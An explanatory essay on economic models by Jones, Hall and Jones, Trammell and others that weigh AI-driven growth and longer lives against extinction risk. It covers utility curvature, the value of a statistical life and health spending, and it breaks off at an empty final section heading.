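# Why Longer Life Keeps Its Value While Extra Consumption Loses It, and What This Implies for Accepting Extinction Risk from AI

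## The question and the concepts it needs

Advanced artificial intelligence could make people far richer and let them live far longer. Many AI researchers also warn that machines smarter than humans could wipe humanity out if their goals conflicted with ours. Economists have a method for weighing gains in income against risks to life, which government agencies use to judge road-safety and pollution rules. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) applied this method to AI, asking how big a chance of extinction a society should accept in return for the benefits AI would bring if nothing went wrong.

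His answer depends heavily on which benefits AI brings. If AI only speeds up economic growth, from 2% a year to 10%, consumption per person would rise about twelvefold in 25 years, compared with an increase of about two-thirds under ordinary growth. On a conventional assumption about how quickly extra consumption loses its value (γ = 2, in notation explained below), Jones finds that this gain justifies an extinction risk of up to 4.9%. If AI also halves the death rate, so that life expectancy rises from 100 years to 200, the acceptable risk rises to 29.0%. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, a 2024 article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Jones said this jump surprised him. He also cautioned that his results are not predictions or recommendations.

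Both percentages are values of the risk cutoff δ*, the highest one-time probability of human extinction at which using AI still raises expected welfare in the model. When society switches the AI on, there is a probability δ that everyone dies. Otherwise, people enjoy faster growth, and perhaps lower mortality, from then on. Jones acknowledges that the model omits the options of waiting until the technology is safer and of spending money to make it safer.

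The reasoning began well before the worry about AI. In 1973 the economist Dan Usher proposed counting gains in life expectancy as part of economic growth. Rosen (1988), in *The Value of Changes in Life Expectancy*, worked out what a person would pay to lower the risk of dying at a given age. In 2007 Hall and Jones, in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, used the contrast between consumption and length of life to explain why Americans devote a growing share of their resources to health. Someone who already owns two cars gets little from a third but a lot from another year of life. Jones then applied the same description of well-being to AI. The 4.9% and 29.0% figures come from his 2023 working paper, and he published the journal version, *The AI Dilemma* (2024), in *American Economic Review: Insights*.

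### The argument in five premises

The step from "AI would lengthen lives" to "a large extinction risk is worth taking" needs five premises.

1. **Extra consumption saturates.** Each further dollar that a person spends in a year adds less to her well-being than the dollar before, and the decline is so steep that even enormous riches add only a modest amount.
2. **Extra years of life do not saturate.** A further year at the same level of consumption adds as much well-being as any earlier year did.
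3. **Years saved and years lost to extinction therefore count in the same unit.** A decision-maker can set one directly against the other, without first converting either into money of shrinking value.
4. **AI would cut mortality greatly.** Jones's illustration is a fall by half.
5. **The right sum is the one that Jones's planner computes.** This planner is an imaginary decision-maker who adds up the well-being of everyone who ever lives, gives later years less weight, and multiplies the total by the probability that humanity survives.

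Anyone who grants all five claims should accept a far larger risk for long life than for wealth alone. But some of the claims are better supported than others. The risks people take and the amounts they pay for safety give some evidence of how quickly extra consumption loses its value. That added years keep their full value is an assumption the basic model makes when it adds up the value of a lifetime.

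Jones's phrase for the third premise is "in the same units." In the simplest version of his model, the yearly chance of extinction and the yearly chance of ordinary death add together, and only their total matters. A medical advance that removed one percentage point of yearly mortality would therefore exactly offset one added point of yearly extinction risk. That is a reasonable way for a person to look at her own survival. But Jones points out that his planner also treats the death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance that everybody dies, because each individual faces the same odds either way. He grants that many people instinctively treat the two differently, and that this could lead to more conservative cutoffs.

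Jones supports the claim about mortality by arguing that an AI able to raise growth to 10% a year would surely produce medical innovations too. He mentions protein folding, drug discovery and the reading of medical images as early signs, but he does not estimate how likely mortality is to halve. The fifth premise is ethical. The planner's total includes people whose birth depends on the choice, which makes her a total utilitarian. Someone who cared only about people already alive would count only their years.

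### Well-being, risk and time

Economists call the well-being a person gets from one year of life *flow utility*. Here it depends only on the person's consumption that year, c, and is written u(c). Death is assigned a utility of zero. Rosen explained that this choice is harmless because decisions about mortal risk depend only on the difference in utility between being alive and being dead, and subtracting the utility of death from both leaves that difference unchanged. On Jones's scale, a year at today's average American consumption gives 6 units of utility.

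Fixing the zero makes the level of utility matter in choices about length of life, as Hall and Jones stress. If every year of life gave people 3 more units of utility whatever they consumed, they would give up more goods to gain a year. In most of economics, adding such a constant to everybody's utility would change no choices, because choices between goods depend on differences in utility.

*Marginal utility* is the flow utility that one more dollar of consumption adds. The *curvature*, γ, determines how fast marginal utility falls as people get richer. When a person's consumption doubles, an extra dollar adds half as much utility as before if γ = 1 (logarithmic utility), and a quarter as much if γ = 2.

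When outcomes are uncertain, economists multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add the results to get *expected utility*. Someone with a 90% chance of living through a year worth 6 units and a 10% chance of being dead, worth 0, has an expected utility of 5.4. She would willingly take that risk instead of a certain 6 units only if survival brought at least 6.67. The planner's decision about AI has the same form, with the whole human future in place of the single year.

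The *mortality rate*, m, is the chance of dying within a year. If it is the same at every age, life expectancy is 1/m, which is 100 years at 1% and 200 years at 0.5%. This assumption means that people don't age, so a woman of 90 is as likely to reach her next birthday as a girl of 9. Even with a life expectancy of 100, half of people would die before 70. Hall and Jones call the assumption "simple but unrealistic" and use death rates that vary by age in their full model. Jones keeps it for AI, and the doubling of life expectancy from halved mortality depends on it.

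*Discounting* means giving a future year less weight than the present one. At a pure discount rate of 1% a year, well-being 70 years away counts about half as much as well-being now. Mortality has a similar effect, because in Rosen's equations a person gives less weight to a year she may not live to see. Births raise the weight of future years in the planner's sum by adding people to them. The *effective discount rate* combines all three as r = ρ − b + m, where ρ is the pure discount rate, b the birth rate and m the mortality rate. Jones sets ρ − b at 1% and m at 1%, so r is 2%, and an average person's flow utility 35 years from now gets half the weight it gets today. If mortality halves, r falls to 1.5%, and the weight takes 46 years to halve. Longer life enters the planner's sum only through this change in weights, as later years count for more because more people are alive to enjoy them.

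### What a year of life is worth

To set lives against growth, Jones also needs to know how people trade safety for goods. He takes this from the *value of a statistical life*, or VSL. The EPA, the American environmental regulator, defines it as the total that a large group of people would pay for small cuts in their own risk of dying, where the cuts are just big enough that the group can expect one fewer death that year. A 2024 memo from the U.S. Coast Guard gives the example of a VSL of $13.2 million. If 100,000 people each pay $132 to eliminate a 1 in 100,000 risk of dying, they spend $13.2 million in total and prevent one death on average. The memo adds that, despite its name, the VSL doesn't put a price on any particular person's life.

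The figure can also change over time. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis*, the department planned from 2013 to adjust its value every year for changes in prices and real incomes.

Jones starts from a VSL of about $10 million for a 40-year-old who might live another 40 years, which averages $250,000 a year. Consumption per person in the United States is around $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth a little over six times what a person consumes in it. This ratio, which Jones rounds to 6, is the *value of a life-year*, v(c), and every cutoff he computes depends on it.

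A year can be worth more than everything consumed in it because v measures the year in a person's last dollars, the ones she would miss least. The year also includes the benefit of her first dollars, which paid for food and shelter. If each dollar did her equal good, and she got nothing from life beyond what those dollars brought, v would be exactly 1. A value of 6 means that a person would give up roughly 6% of a year's consumption, about $2,400, to avoid a 1% chance of losing one year of life. This describes small trades, so it doesn't imply that anyone would give up six years' consumption for one extra year.

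The estimate of v is rough, and most of the obvious corrections would raise it. Using the Coast Guard's $13.2 million instead of $10 million raises v to about 8. The estimate also weights all 40 years equally. Discounting later years at 3% a year, for example, makes the 40 years equivalent to about 23, so with the original $10 million each is worth about $430,000, or nearly 11 years' consumption. The estimate of 6 is also an average for a rich country. In Jones's model, v is lower for people who consume less, so they would be more willing to accept extinction risk in exchange for growth.

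These uncertainties affect the case based on wealth much more than the case based on longer life. Replacing 6 with 11 in Jones's formula, with γ still at 2, lowers the cutoff for faster growth alone from 4.9% to about 2.8%. The cutoff with halved mortality falls only from 29% to about 27%, because the planner is mostly trading years of life for other years of life, so their dollar value has little effect.

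## Why extra consumption saturates

For flow utility, Jones uses a formula that is standard in macroeconomics:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

When γ is exactly 1, the second term becomes the natural logarithm of c.

The constant ū doesn't affect choices between goods, but the formula needs it when death is an option. With γ = 2, the second term is −1/c, which is negative at every level of consumption and approaches zero as consumption grows. Without ū, even the richest person would be better off dead, because death has a utility of zero. Adding ū raises utility at every level of consumption so that life is worth living. When γ is above 1, the second term never rises above zero, so flow utility never rises above ū, the utility ceiling.

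The height of the ceiling follows from what a year of life is worth today. Measure consumption in multiples of the current American average, so that c = 1 today. With γ = 2, an extra unit of consumption adds 1/c² to utility, and the value of a life-year, u(c)/(u′(c)c), works out as ūc − 1. Jones's estimate is that this equals 6 when c = 1, so ū must be 7 and

u(c) = 7 − 1/c.

A year of life at today's consumption is then worth 6. That value rises to 6.5 if consumption doubles, 6.9 if it grows tenfold, and 7 if it becomes infinite. The first doubling therefore provides half of the possible gain, and infinite consumption would make a year of life only one-sixth better than it is now.

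Suppose society could take a single gamble that either kills everyone or gives everyone infinite consumption from then on. If it refuses, consumption stays at today's level forever. With an extinction probability of p, the gamble is worth 7 × (1 − p) and refusing is worth 6, so the gamble is better only if p is below 1 in 7, or about 14%. Doubling consumption, rather than making it infinite, would justify a risk of up to 1 in 13. In Jones's second model, where people grow richer even without AI, infinite consumption justifies a risk of only about 7%.

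Logarithmic utility has no ceiling. With the same calibration, u(c) = 6 + log c, so every doubling of consumption adds 0.69 however rich people already are. A thousandfold increase takes utility to 12.9, more than twice today's level, so a planner would accept slightly worse than even odds of survival to get it. Near today's consumption, though, the two curves are almost identical. Both start at 6 with the same slope, so they imply nearly the same value for a 1% pay rise. The choice of γ starts to matter when the formula is used to value consumption far beyond anything people have had.

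### How long to run a dangerous AI

In Jones's first model, society runs a powerful AI for T years and then shuts it down for good. While the AI runs, consumption grows at a rate g of 10% a year, and each year there is a 1% chance, δ, that the AI kills everyone. (In his second model, δ is a one-time probability.) To keep the problem simple, all the growth and danger arrive at the start, and the survivors then consume the same amount forever. Jones says that his hazard rates are "completely made up". He also considers 10% growth a generous assumption about AI, since American growth has averaged 2% for 150 years.

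The planner chooses T to maximise the probability of survival multiplied by the survivors' utility:

e^(−δT) × u(e^(gT))

The full welfare sum also includes the size of the population and the discount rate, but neither affects the answer, according to the summary of Jones's 2023 lecture at Markus' Academy, a Princeton lecture series. A larger population, for example, proportionally increases both the number of people who gain from growth and the number who die if things go wrong.

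To find the best moment to stop, consider running the AI for one more year. The cost is a chance δ of losing u(c). The benefit is g × c more consumption, with each unit worth u′(c). Continuing pays as long as g·c·u′(c) is greater than δ·u(c). Dividing both by δ·c·u′(c) leaves the value of a life-year on one side, and the planner should stop at the consumption level c* where

v(c*) = g/δ.

With 10% growth and a 1% hazard, g/δ is 10. Society should therefore run the AI until v, the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption, reaches 10, up from 6 today. Growth raises v because richer people have more to lose by dying and get less from another dollar. How much growth this takes depends on the curvature of utility. With logarithmic utility, v is 6 + log c, so consumption has to rise 55-fold. With γ = 2, v is 7c − 1, so a 57% rise is enough.

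| Curvature | Years the AI runs | Final consumption (today = 1) | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| γ = 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| γ = 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

For comparison, Jones notes that American income per person has risen about 18-fold since 1870, and that U.S. living standards are around 50 times those of the poorest countries. The planner with logarithmic utility would accept a one-in-three chance of ending humanity for a gain of that size.

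If the hazard is 2% a year, g/δ falls to 5. That is below 6, so the planner never switches the AI on under any of the three curvatures. The break-even hazard is 10% divided by 6, or about 1.7% a year, for all three. In this model, curvature affects when she switches the AI off but not whether she switches it on.

A safer AI widens the gap between the planners. At a hazard of 0.5%, the planner with logarithmic utility follows the stopping rule by running the AI for 140 years, with a 50% total chance of extinction. She accepts more total risk from the safer AI because she runs it for so much longer. The planner with γ = 2 runs it for 11 years, with a total risk of about 5%, hardly more than before.

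Income also matters. When γ = 2, someone who consumes half the American average has a v of only 2.5. Even at a 2% hazard, she would run the AI for over five years, while the average American would refuse to start it.

Jones's model assumes that consumption doesn't grow while the AI is off, which favors taking the risk because the planner must choose between dangerous growth and none. Tom Houlden's extension of the model lets consumption grow by 2% a year after the shutdown and spreads the danger over time. Only growth beyond 2% then counts as a benefit of the AI, and extinction destroys a future that would have improved anyway. Among the cases where it was still best to run the AI, the largest change cut the optimal run from 37 years to 15. The change was small where AI brought very fast growth.

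### How far tolerance falls as curvature rises

Some forecasters expect machines that can do every job to produce growth far above 10%. Growiec and Prettner (2026) considered rates of up to 40% in *The Economics of p(doom)*, whose title uses AI researchers' slang for the probability that AI wipes out humanity. In their model, consumption grows by 1.75% a year without an AI takeover. After a takeover, it grows much faster if the AI's goals match ours, and everybody dies immediately if they don't.

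With 30% growth and a discount rate of 3%, their planner tolerates a 45% risk of immediate extinction when γ = 1 (logarithmic utility). She tolerates 0.28% at γ = 1.5, which they consider realistic, and about 0.001%, or one in 87,000, at γ = 2. If extinction were certain to follow a takeover, she would go ahead at γ = 1 as long as humanity had at least 42 years left, but at γ = 1.5 she would require at least 196 years.

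The collapse is this large because of both the curvature of utility and the point where Growiec and Prettner set it to zero, a bare subsistence level of consumption. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level, which would put subsistence at about a dollar a year. A utility curve that starts so low and bends so quickly is almost flat long before it reaches today's incomes. The value of a life-year is about 11 years' consumption when γ = 1, but 430 when γ = 1.5 and 47,000 when γ = 2. Even the middle figure would put the value of a statistical life near $700 million, compared with the $10 million that Jones starts from.

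If we fix the value of a life-year at 6 for every curvature and keep the published growth and discount rates, the tolerable risks are about 59%, 16% and 8% as γ rises from 1 to 2. The drop is still steep, but it is a factor of between seven and eight, compared with about 40,000 in the published figures. Most of the published drop comes from where the utility function is set to zero. The 0.28% figure therefore depends on an enormous value of life as well as on "realistic risk aversion".

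Growiec and Prettner add a caution that also applies to Jones. These models use a single number for both how much people dislike uneven consumption over time and how willing humanity should be to risk extinction, but nobody has shown that the two are linked.

### Whether the ceiling is real

Life today scores 6 and the ceiling is 7, which implies that the average American already has six-sevenths of the maximum well-being that consumption could provide. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a formula that is fitted to a single estimate from today's United States and that economists like partly because it is easy to work with.

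The formula works badly for people much poorer than that. With γ = 2, flow utility hits zero at a seventh of average American consumption, or about $5,700 a year. Billions of people live on less, so the formula implies that their lives are worse than death. Jones, following Rosen, notes that v should not fall below 1, because a person would give up all her consumption to keep the life in which she consumes it. With γ = 2, v drops below 1 at about $11,400. Since the formula goes wrong at a fraction of today's consumption, it's hard to trust it at a hundred times today's level.

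The economist Philip Trammell, in *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, argues that the ceiling on well-being from consumption depends on which goods exist. He imagines a society, named after the Mongol Golden Horde, whose only consumption good is horses. Its economists would find that extra horses add less and less to well-being, and might conclude that further growth would add little. Yet a middle-class American today seems better off than a middle-class member of the Horde could be with any number of horses. Trammell compares people of equal rank because a man with a million horses in a society where others have ten would also get pleasure from his status.

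Some economists answer that this is a problem of measuring inflation. If price indexes gave new products their full value, they say, a smartphone would count as a large amount of extra consumption. William Nordhaus proposed valuing a new kind of good by how much more income people would need to be equally happy without it. Trammell replies that sometimes no amount of income is enough. If unlimited money to spend on horses is still worse than an ordinary income and modern shops, no single measure of "consumption" can apply to both societies.

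His alternative gives each good its own saturating curve and adds up the results. A person who spreads her spending evenly over L different goods consumes C/L of each, and the ceiling on her well-being rises in proportion to L. If both the range of goods and total consumption double, she gets as much from each good as before but has twice as many goods, so her well-being doubles. On Jones's scale it would go from 6 to 12, which would justify a one-shot gamble with up to a 50% chance of extinction, compared with only 14% for infinite quantities of today's goods. A cure for depression would count as a new good, and so would an experience that nobody has had yet.

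History gives the idea some support. *New Goods and the Transition to a New Economy*, a study of American growth between 1800 and 2000, found that including new goods reduces the need to assume satiation points when explaining why people left farming. It estimated that economic welfare grew by 1.5% to 10% a year, depending on the measure. Over two centuries, those rates compound to gains of about 20-fold and nearly 200 million-fold, a range too wide to settle how far new goods have raised the ceiling.

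Many new products don't raise the ceiling on how much people can gain from consumption. Trammell's example is a loaf twice the size of the old one, which gives people nothing they couldn't have had by buying two. He also finds it very plausible that people today are close to the ceiling for existing goods. If AI mainly made existing goods cheaper, Jones's low tolerance for risk would still hold. Some of the new goods would arrive later even without AI, so extinction would deprive people of those too.

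Trammell suggests a way to estimate how fast the ceiling rises. People behave as if γ were high when they choose between shares and bonds, but as if it were low when they save for a future in which they expect to be richer anyway. New products could explain the difference, because they give people a reason to want money later. If choices about risk implied γ = 2 and choices about saving implied γ = 1, the range of goods would be growing half as fast as consumption. But Trammell points out that habits and rivalry with neighbours could produce the same pattern, and he doesn't claim that new products are the main cause. In the abstract of his paper on the subject, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *Growth models and new goods* (2023), he also concludes that models that ignore new products overstate how far growth will turn people away from consumption and towards other things. For Jones's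 planner, those other things would include safety.

Jones defends the ceiling because its absence leads to conclusions few people would accept. If γ is 1 or below, infinite consumption is worth any risk short of certain extinction, which he calls "unappealing". Trammell's model has a similar problem if the range of goods always keeps pace with consumption. Well-being in Jones's first model would then grow by 10% a year against a 1% annual risk of extinction, and the planner would never switch the AI off, even though running it forever makes extinction certain.

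That is a good reason to doubt that well-being can grow without limit, but it doesn't show that the limit is anywhere near 7. A one-shot gamble with a 25% chance of extinction is worth taking if success makes each year worth more than 8, a third better than an average American year now. Ruling out such gambles on grounds of wealth alone requires the limit to be below 8, even after everything AI will invent.

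## Why an extra year of life does not saturate in the standard model

A ceiling on flow utility limits how good any single year can be, but not the number of years. In a set of slides on AI, Jones (2025) argued that people who already live well don't need a fourth flat-screen TV, but they do need more years to enjoy what they have. This reasoning comes from the short model that Hall and Jones built in 2007 to explain health spending.

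### How the model adds up a lifetime

Let x be a person's life expectancy, and suppose that her chance of dying is 1/x a year at every age. The probability that she is still alive after t years is then e^(−t/x). If she consumes c in every year that she lives and doesn't discount the future, her expected lifetime utility is

∫₀^∞ e^(−t/x) u(c) dt = x·u(c),

which is the number of years she can expect to live multiplied by the utility of each.

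On Jones's scale, a year of life at today's average American consumption is worth 6, so 80 expected years are worth 480. An 81st year adds another 6, and so would a 101st or a 501st. Doubling consumption throughout the 80 years would raise the total to 520, as would living 6.7 years longer at today's consumption. Infinite consumption would raise it to 560, as would 13.3 extra years.

Added years keep their full value because the model multiplies utility per year by the number of years. Hall and Jones did not derive this from evidence about how people feel about very long lives, and the model leaves out the possibility that people get bored or finish what they wanted to do. In their full model, each year gets about 1.7% less weight than the one before, so a distant year adds less to today's total, but it still gives the person as much utility as any other year when she reaches it.

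Cuts in mortality become more valuable as mortality falls. Reducing the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.9% adds 11 years to life expectancy, while reducing it from 0.5% to 0.4% adds 50. This is because someone who survives this year can expect to live longer when the risk of dying in later years is low. In Hall and Jones's full model, too, a fall in future death rates raises the amount worth spending on health today.

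### Why richer years cannot replace longer lives

This would matter much less if a person could fit the enjoyment of two lifetimes into one. Rosen linked the value of a longer life to how well consumption in one year can substitute for consumption in another.

A retired woman has savings equal to 40 years of today's average consumption, and they earn no interest. If utility were proportional to consumption, she would get the same total utility from spending her savings over 40 years or 80, so she would pay nothing for the extra 40 years. With γ = 2 and a ceiling of 7 on annual utility, living 40 years at today's average consumption gives her 240 units, while living 80 years at half that level gives her 400, so the longer life is worth much more to her even with no extra money.

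Her total peaks at 490 units, when the savings last 140 years and she lives on about $11,400 a year. Stretching them further lowers the total, because each added year takes more from the other years than it contributes. Rosen found that when consumption is this low, the usual formula for the value of life gives the perverse result that people appear willing to pay for a *higher* risk of death.

A person living on fixed savings wants more years if the *consumption elasticity of utility* is below 1, and fewer, richer years if it is above 1. This elasticity is the percentage by which flow utility rises when consumption rises by 1%. It equals u′(c)c/u(c), which is 1/v. At today's American average it is 1/6, so a 1% rise in consumption raises a year's utility by a sixth of 1%. Rosen's savers value an extra year at v − 1 years' consumption, or 5 instead of 6, because they also have to pay for what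 they consume in it.

The elasticity depends on the level of utility as well as its slope, so it depends on the constant ū. Someone whose utility is 7 − 1/c and someone whose utility is 3 − 1/c would save the same amounts and take the same financial gambles. But at c = 1, a year of life gives the first person 6 units of utility and the second 2, so the first would give up three times as much consumption for an extra year. The constant can be inferred only from choices about risks to life, so Hall and Jones set it using the VSL.

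Hall and Jones point out that many earlier studies left out the constant and kept γ between 0 and 1. The elasticity is then 1 − γ at every income, so a year of life is always worth the same multiple of consumption. Adding the constant let them use values of γ above 1, for which the elasticity falls as people get richer. With γ = 2, it falls from 1/6 today to 1/13 when consumption doubles, and to 1/69 when consumption rises tenfold.

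### How much to spend on staying alive

In the basic model, a person receives an income y each year and divides it between consumption c and health spending h:

c + h = y.

Health spending h lengthens her life x according to a *health production function*, x = f(h), which describes what medicine can do. An imaginary planner chooses consumption c and health spending h to maximise f(h)·u(c).

Suppose the planner has one more dollar a year to allocate. Spent on consumption, it adds u′(c) to each of x years. Spent on health, it adds f′(h) years, each worth u(c). The best division makes the two gains equal:

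f′(h)·u(c) = f(h)·u′(c).

Rearranging gives Hall and Jones's main condition:

h/c = health elasticity / consumption elasticity.

The *health elasticity* is the percentage by which life expectancy rises when health spending rises by 1%. Since the consumption elasticity is 1/v, the planner should set the ratio of health spending to consumption equal to v times the health elasticity.

For example, suppose that 1% more health spending always lengthens life by 0.05%. With v = 6, health spending should be 0.05 × 6 = 0.3 times consumption, which is 23% of income. Now let income grow about two and a half times. With γ = 2, the best plan is to double consumption, which raises v to 13. Health spending should then be 0.65 times consumption, or 39% of income. Health spending more than quadruples, but life expectancy rises by less than 8%, for example from 80 years to about 86. Although medicine adds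 little life for the money, the planner keeps spending more on it because extra consumption is now worth much less relative to extra life.

The basic model holds income constant, so applying it to growth is a shortcut. Hall and Jones say it predicts the behaviour of their full model quite well.

### The utility of a year and its price

When people say that life becomes more valuable as we get richer, they may mean that a year contains more well-being or that people would give up more goods for an extra year. In Hall and Jones's model, getting richer slightly raises the well-being in a year but enormously raises the amount of goods people would give up for one.

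The price of a year is the utility it contains divided by the utility of an extra dollar, or u(c)/u′(c). Substituting the formula for flow utility gives ūc^γ − c/(γ−1), which is 7c² − c when γ = 2 and ū = 7.

| Consumption (today = 1) | Utility of a year | Price of a year, in years of today's consumption | Price as a multiple of the person's own consumption, v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
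| 2 | 6.5 | 26 | 13 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 690 | 69 |
| 100 | 6.99 | 69,900 | 699 |

When consumption rises tenfold, a year of life becomes 15% better, but the price a person would pay for it rises 115-fold, nearly all of it because an extra dollar is worth much less to a richer person. These prices apply only to small changes in risk. An average American today would give up 0.6% of a year's consumption to avoid a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing one year of life. Someone who consumes ten times as much would give up about 7%.

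The gap between utility and price can be large even when no one gets richer. In one version of their model, Hall and Jones let health affect the quality of life, using surveys in which a year at age 65 is rated about 22% below a year at age 20. Because the 65-year-old's last dollars of consumption add so little to her utility, she would give up 82% of her consumption to have the health of a 20-year-old.

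Confusing the two meanings has caused trouble in public policy. In 1996 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body, published an assessment that valued a death at $1.5 million in rich countries and $100,000 in poor ones. Critics thought this grossly unfair. Courard-Hauri and Lauer (2012), in *Taking "All Men Are Created Equal" Seriously*, argue that such differences measure how much people value an extra dollar, not how much they value their lives. They assume that everybody's life is worth the same and use the dollar figures to work out how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer.

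Jones's formula is close to their assumption for rich people but not for poor people. Someone who consumes a third of the American average gets 4 units of utility from a year of life, while the average American gets 6. The American's year is priced 13.5 times as high but provides only 1.5 times the utility.

Jones's planner uses prices to set ū, but her extinction calculation adds up only utility. If people in a distant future consume a hundred times as much as we do, each year of life they lose to extinction lowers her total by 6.99 units, not by the year's price of 69,900.

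### How fast the price rises with income

The formula for the price also shows how quickly it should rise as people get richer. When consumption grows by 1%, the utility of a year rises by 1/v percent and the utility of a dollar falls by γ percent. The price is the ratio of the two, so its elasticity with respect to consumption is

γ + 1/v.

With v = 6, the elasticity of the price of a year of life with respect to consumption is 2.17 when γ = 2 and 1.17 when γ = 1. If consumption grows by 2% a year and γ = 2, the price of a year of life grows by about 4.3% a year and doubles in 16 years, while consumption takes 35 years to double. The income elasticities are the same if consumption keeps pace with income, and somewhat lower if health takes a growing share of income.

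The 1/v term is the part of the increase that comes from each year being better, and γ is the part that comes from an extra dollar adding less utility. As people get richer, v rises, so 1/v shrinks towards zero and the elasticity falls towards γ. A mistake in estimating v therefore has little effect on the elasticity. With γ = 2, raising the estimate of v from 6 to 11 lowers the elasticity from 2.17 to 2.09.

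Even with logarithmic utility, then, the price of a year of life should grow faster than consumption, though the measured VSL may or may not do so. In NBER Reporter's *Research Summary* (2013), Jones described the value of life as rising "disproportionately as we get richer", which is a claim about prices. He also wrote in the working paper *Life and Growth* (2011) that each additional year of life delivers "a positive and growing amount of utility". This is also true, but with γ = 2 and v = 6 the amount can never grow by more than a sixth.

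For the same reason, rich societies value safety more highly relative to growth. In the published version of that paper, Jones (2016) showed that when technologies can kill people as well as make them richer, a society may do best to grow much more slowly than it could, and in some cases to stop growing.

### If new goods make each year better

The claim that a year's utility barely rises assumes that the same amount of consumption always gives the same utility. Trammell disputes this assumption in his argument about new products, and he has since worked with Jones to measure how much difference those products make. In *When GDP Misleads*, Trammell and Jones (2026) estimate that the lifetime utility of Americans may have risen more than fivefold since 1940, whereas applying a fixed utility function to the growth in consumption gives roughly a doubling.

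Trammell and Jones start from the fact that the VSL is lifetime utility divided by the utility of a dollar. Lifetime utility therefore grows at the VSL's growth rate minus the rate at which the utility of a dollar falls. They estimate how fast the utility of a dollar falls from interest rates, since people who save at low interest must expect a dollar to be worth nearly as much to them later as it is now. In one of their calculations for 1940 to 2024, the VSL grows by 6.0% a year in current dollars and the utility of a dollar falls by 3.7% a year. Lifetime utility then grows by 2.3% a year, which compounds to about a sevenfold rise over the period.

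The result is fragile because small errors compound over 84 years. Adding one percentage point to the interest rate cuts the total gain by more than half. If the right rate were four points above the return on Treasury bills, lifetime utility would have fallen by more than half since 1940. The method also can't distinguish life getting better from death getting worse. For example, Trammell notes in *Utility Growth and the VSL* that people might pay more for safety now because fewer of them believe in heaven.

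If utility has grown this fast, a year of life today has far more well-being than a year in 1940 did. That would strengthen the case that added years don't saturate, since years added in the future would be better than today's. But it would also weaken the prediction that richer people always care more about safety, because new products give people more reason to want money. Trammell points out that these products could raise the utility of an extra dollar by a greater proportion than the utility of a year, in which case the VSL would fall as technology improved.

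### What it costs to produce another year

An added year of life is worth as much as any other, but later years cost more to gain because the cheapest ways to save lives tend to come first. Hall and Jones estimate that preventing one death among Americans in their early forties cost about $160,000 in 1950 and $1.9 million in 2000, both in 2000 dollars. In 2000, each year of life saved cost about $8,000 for children under five and $379,000 for people in their early nineties.

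To measure how quickly returns diminish, Hall and Jones estimated how health spending affects health status, which they define as the inverse of the death rate from causes other than accidents and homicide. Spending 1% more on health improves health status by 0.25% to 0.40% for the very young and the middle-aged, but by only 0.042% for the oldest group. Doubling health spending would therefore improve health status by roughly 20% to 30% for a typical middle-aged group, but by about 3% for the very old.

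These estimates depend on Hall and Jones's assumption that medical technology and health spending together account for two-thirds of the fall in mortality between 1950 and 2000. They attribute the rest to factors such as education, less smoking and cleaner air. They support their assumption with research on particular treatments, especially for heart disease, but concede that it would be "a stretch" to call the figure a consensus. Some studies of American medicine find that extra spending achieves very little. When Hall and Jones lower the fraction to one-half, the returns to health spending diminish faster.

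Extra money also can't buy more life when no effective treatment exists. *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI* (Pethokoukis, 2026) quotes Trammell and Jones's example of Nathan Rothschild, the richest person in the world in the 1830s, who died at 58 of an infection that $10 of antibiotics could probably cure today. Rothschild would presumably have paid a fortune for another year, but his health elasticity was close to zero, so spending more would have done little to extend his life.

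The share of income spent on health therefore rises with income only if the consumption elasticity falls faster than the health elasticity, a comparison Hall and Jones call a race. The consumption elasticity falls because people have less use for extra goods, and the health elasticity falls because medicine has less to offer. If it became impossible to live beyond 100, for instance, health spending would eventually stop rising, however little people gained from other goods.

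In the example with a health elasticity of 0.05, the result depends heavily on the curvature of utility. If γ = 2, doubling consumption raises v from 6 to 13, so the health share rises unless the health elasticity falls by more than half. With logarithmic utility, v rises only to 6.7, so a fall of just over 10% in the health elasticity is enough to stop the share from rising.

A rising health share doesn't by itself show that added years keep their full value. Hall and Jones note that the share would still rise if lifetime utility were x^α·u(c), even with α close to zero, because α changes the level of health spending but not whether returns to consumption diminish faster than returns to health spending.

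### The projections to 2050

Hall and Jones's full model divides Americans into 20 age groups, each with its own death rate and returns to health spending. A planner who gives equal weight to everyone alive chooses how much to spend on each group. Income per person grows by 2.31% a year, its average rate between 1950 and 2000.

For the baseline, Hall and Jones choose γ = 2, which they consider reasonable given research on saving, asset prices and labour supply. They set ū so that the VSL of people aged 35 to 39 in 2000 is $3 million. This is towards the low end of estimates published at the time, which ranged from about $2 million to $9 million, and well below the $10 million that Jones later used in his work on AI, even allowing for inflation.

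The low VSL helps the model match what Americans actually spent on health. Health took 15.4% of resources in 2000, roughly the best share under the baseline. With a VSL of $5 million, the best share would have been 28%, almost twice the actual figure. The close match in 2000 is therefore weak evidence for the model. Its more distinctive prediction is that the share should keep rising.

The optimal health share in 2050 ranges from 23% to 45% across the nine scenarios and exceeds 30% in most of them. The lowest figure comes from near-logarithmic utility (γ = 1.01), where the share declines over time because the returns to medicine diminish faster than the returns to consumption. A different value of a statistical life (VSL) mostly shifts the whole path up or down, while a different γ changes its slope.

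All this spending adds less than five years to life expectancy at birth, which rises from 76.9 years in 2000 to about 81.5 in 2050, with similar results in every scenario. If the health share reaches 30%, health spending per person will have grown about sixfold over those 50 years. Hall and Jones suspect that returns to health spending diminish too fast in their model, because life expectancy would reach 85.5 by 2050 if it kept rising as fast as it did in the second half of the twentieth century.

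The planner in these projections would choose far more years of life if they cost less to produce, but diminishing returns in producing them limit the gain to five years. In Jones's AI scenario, mortality halves at no cost, so life expectancy can rise by a hundred years without facing those diminishing returns.

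## Does the value of life rise faster than income in the data?

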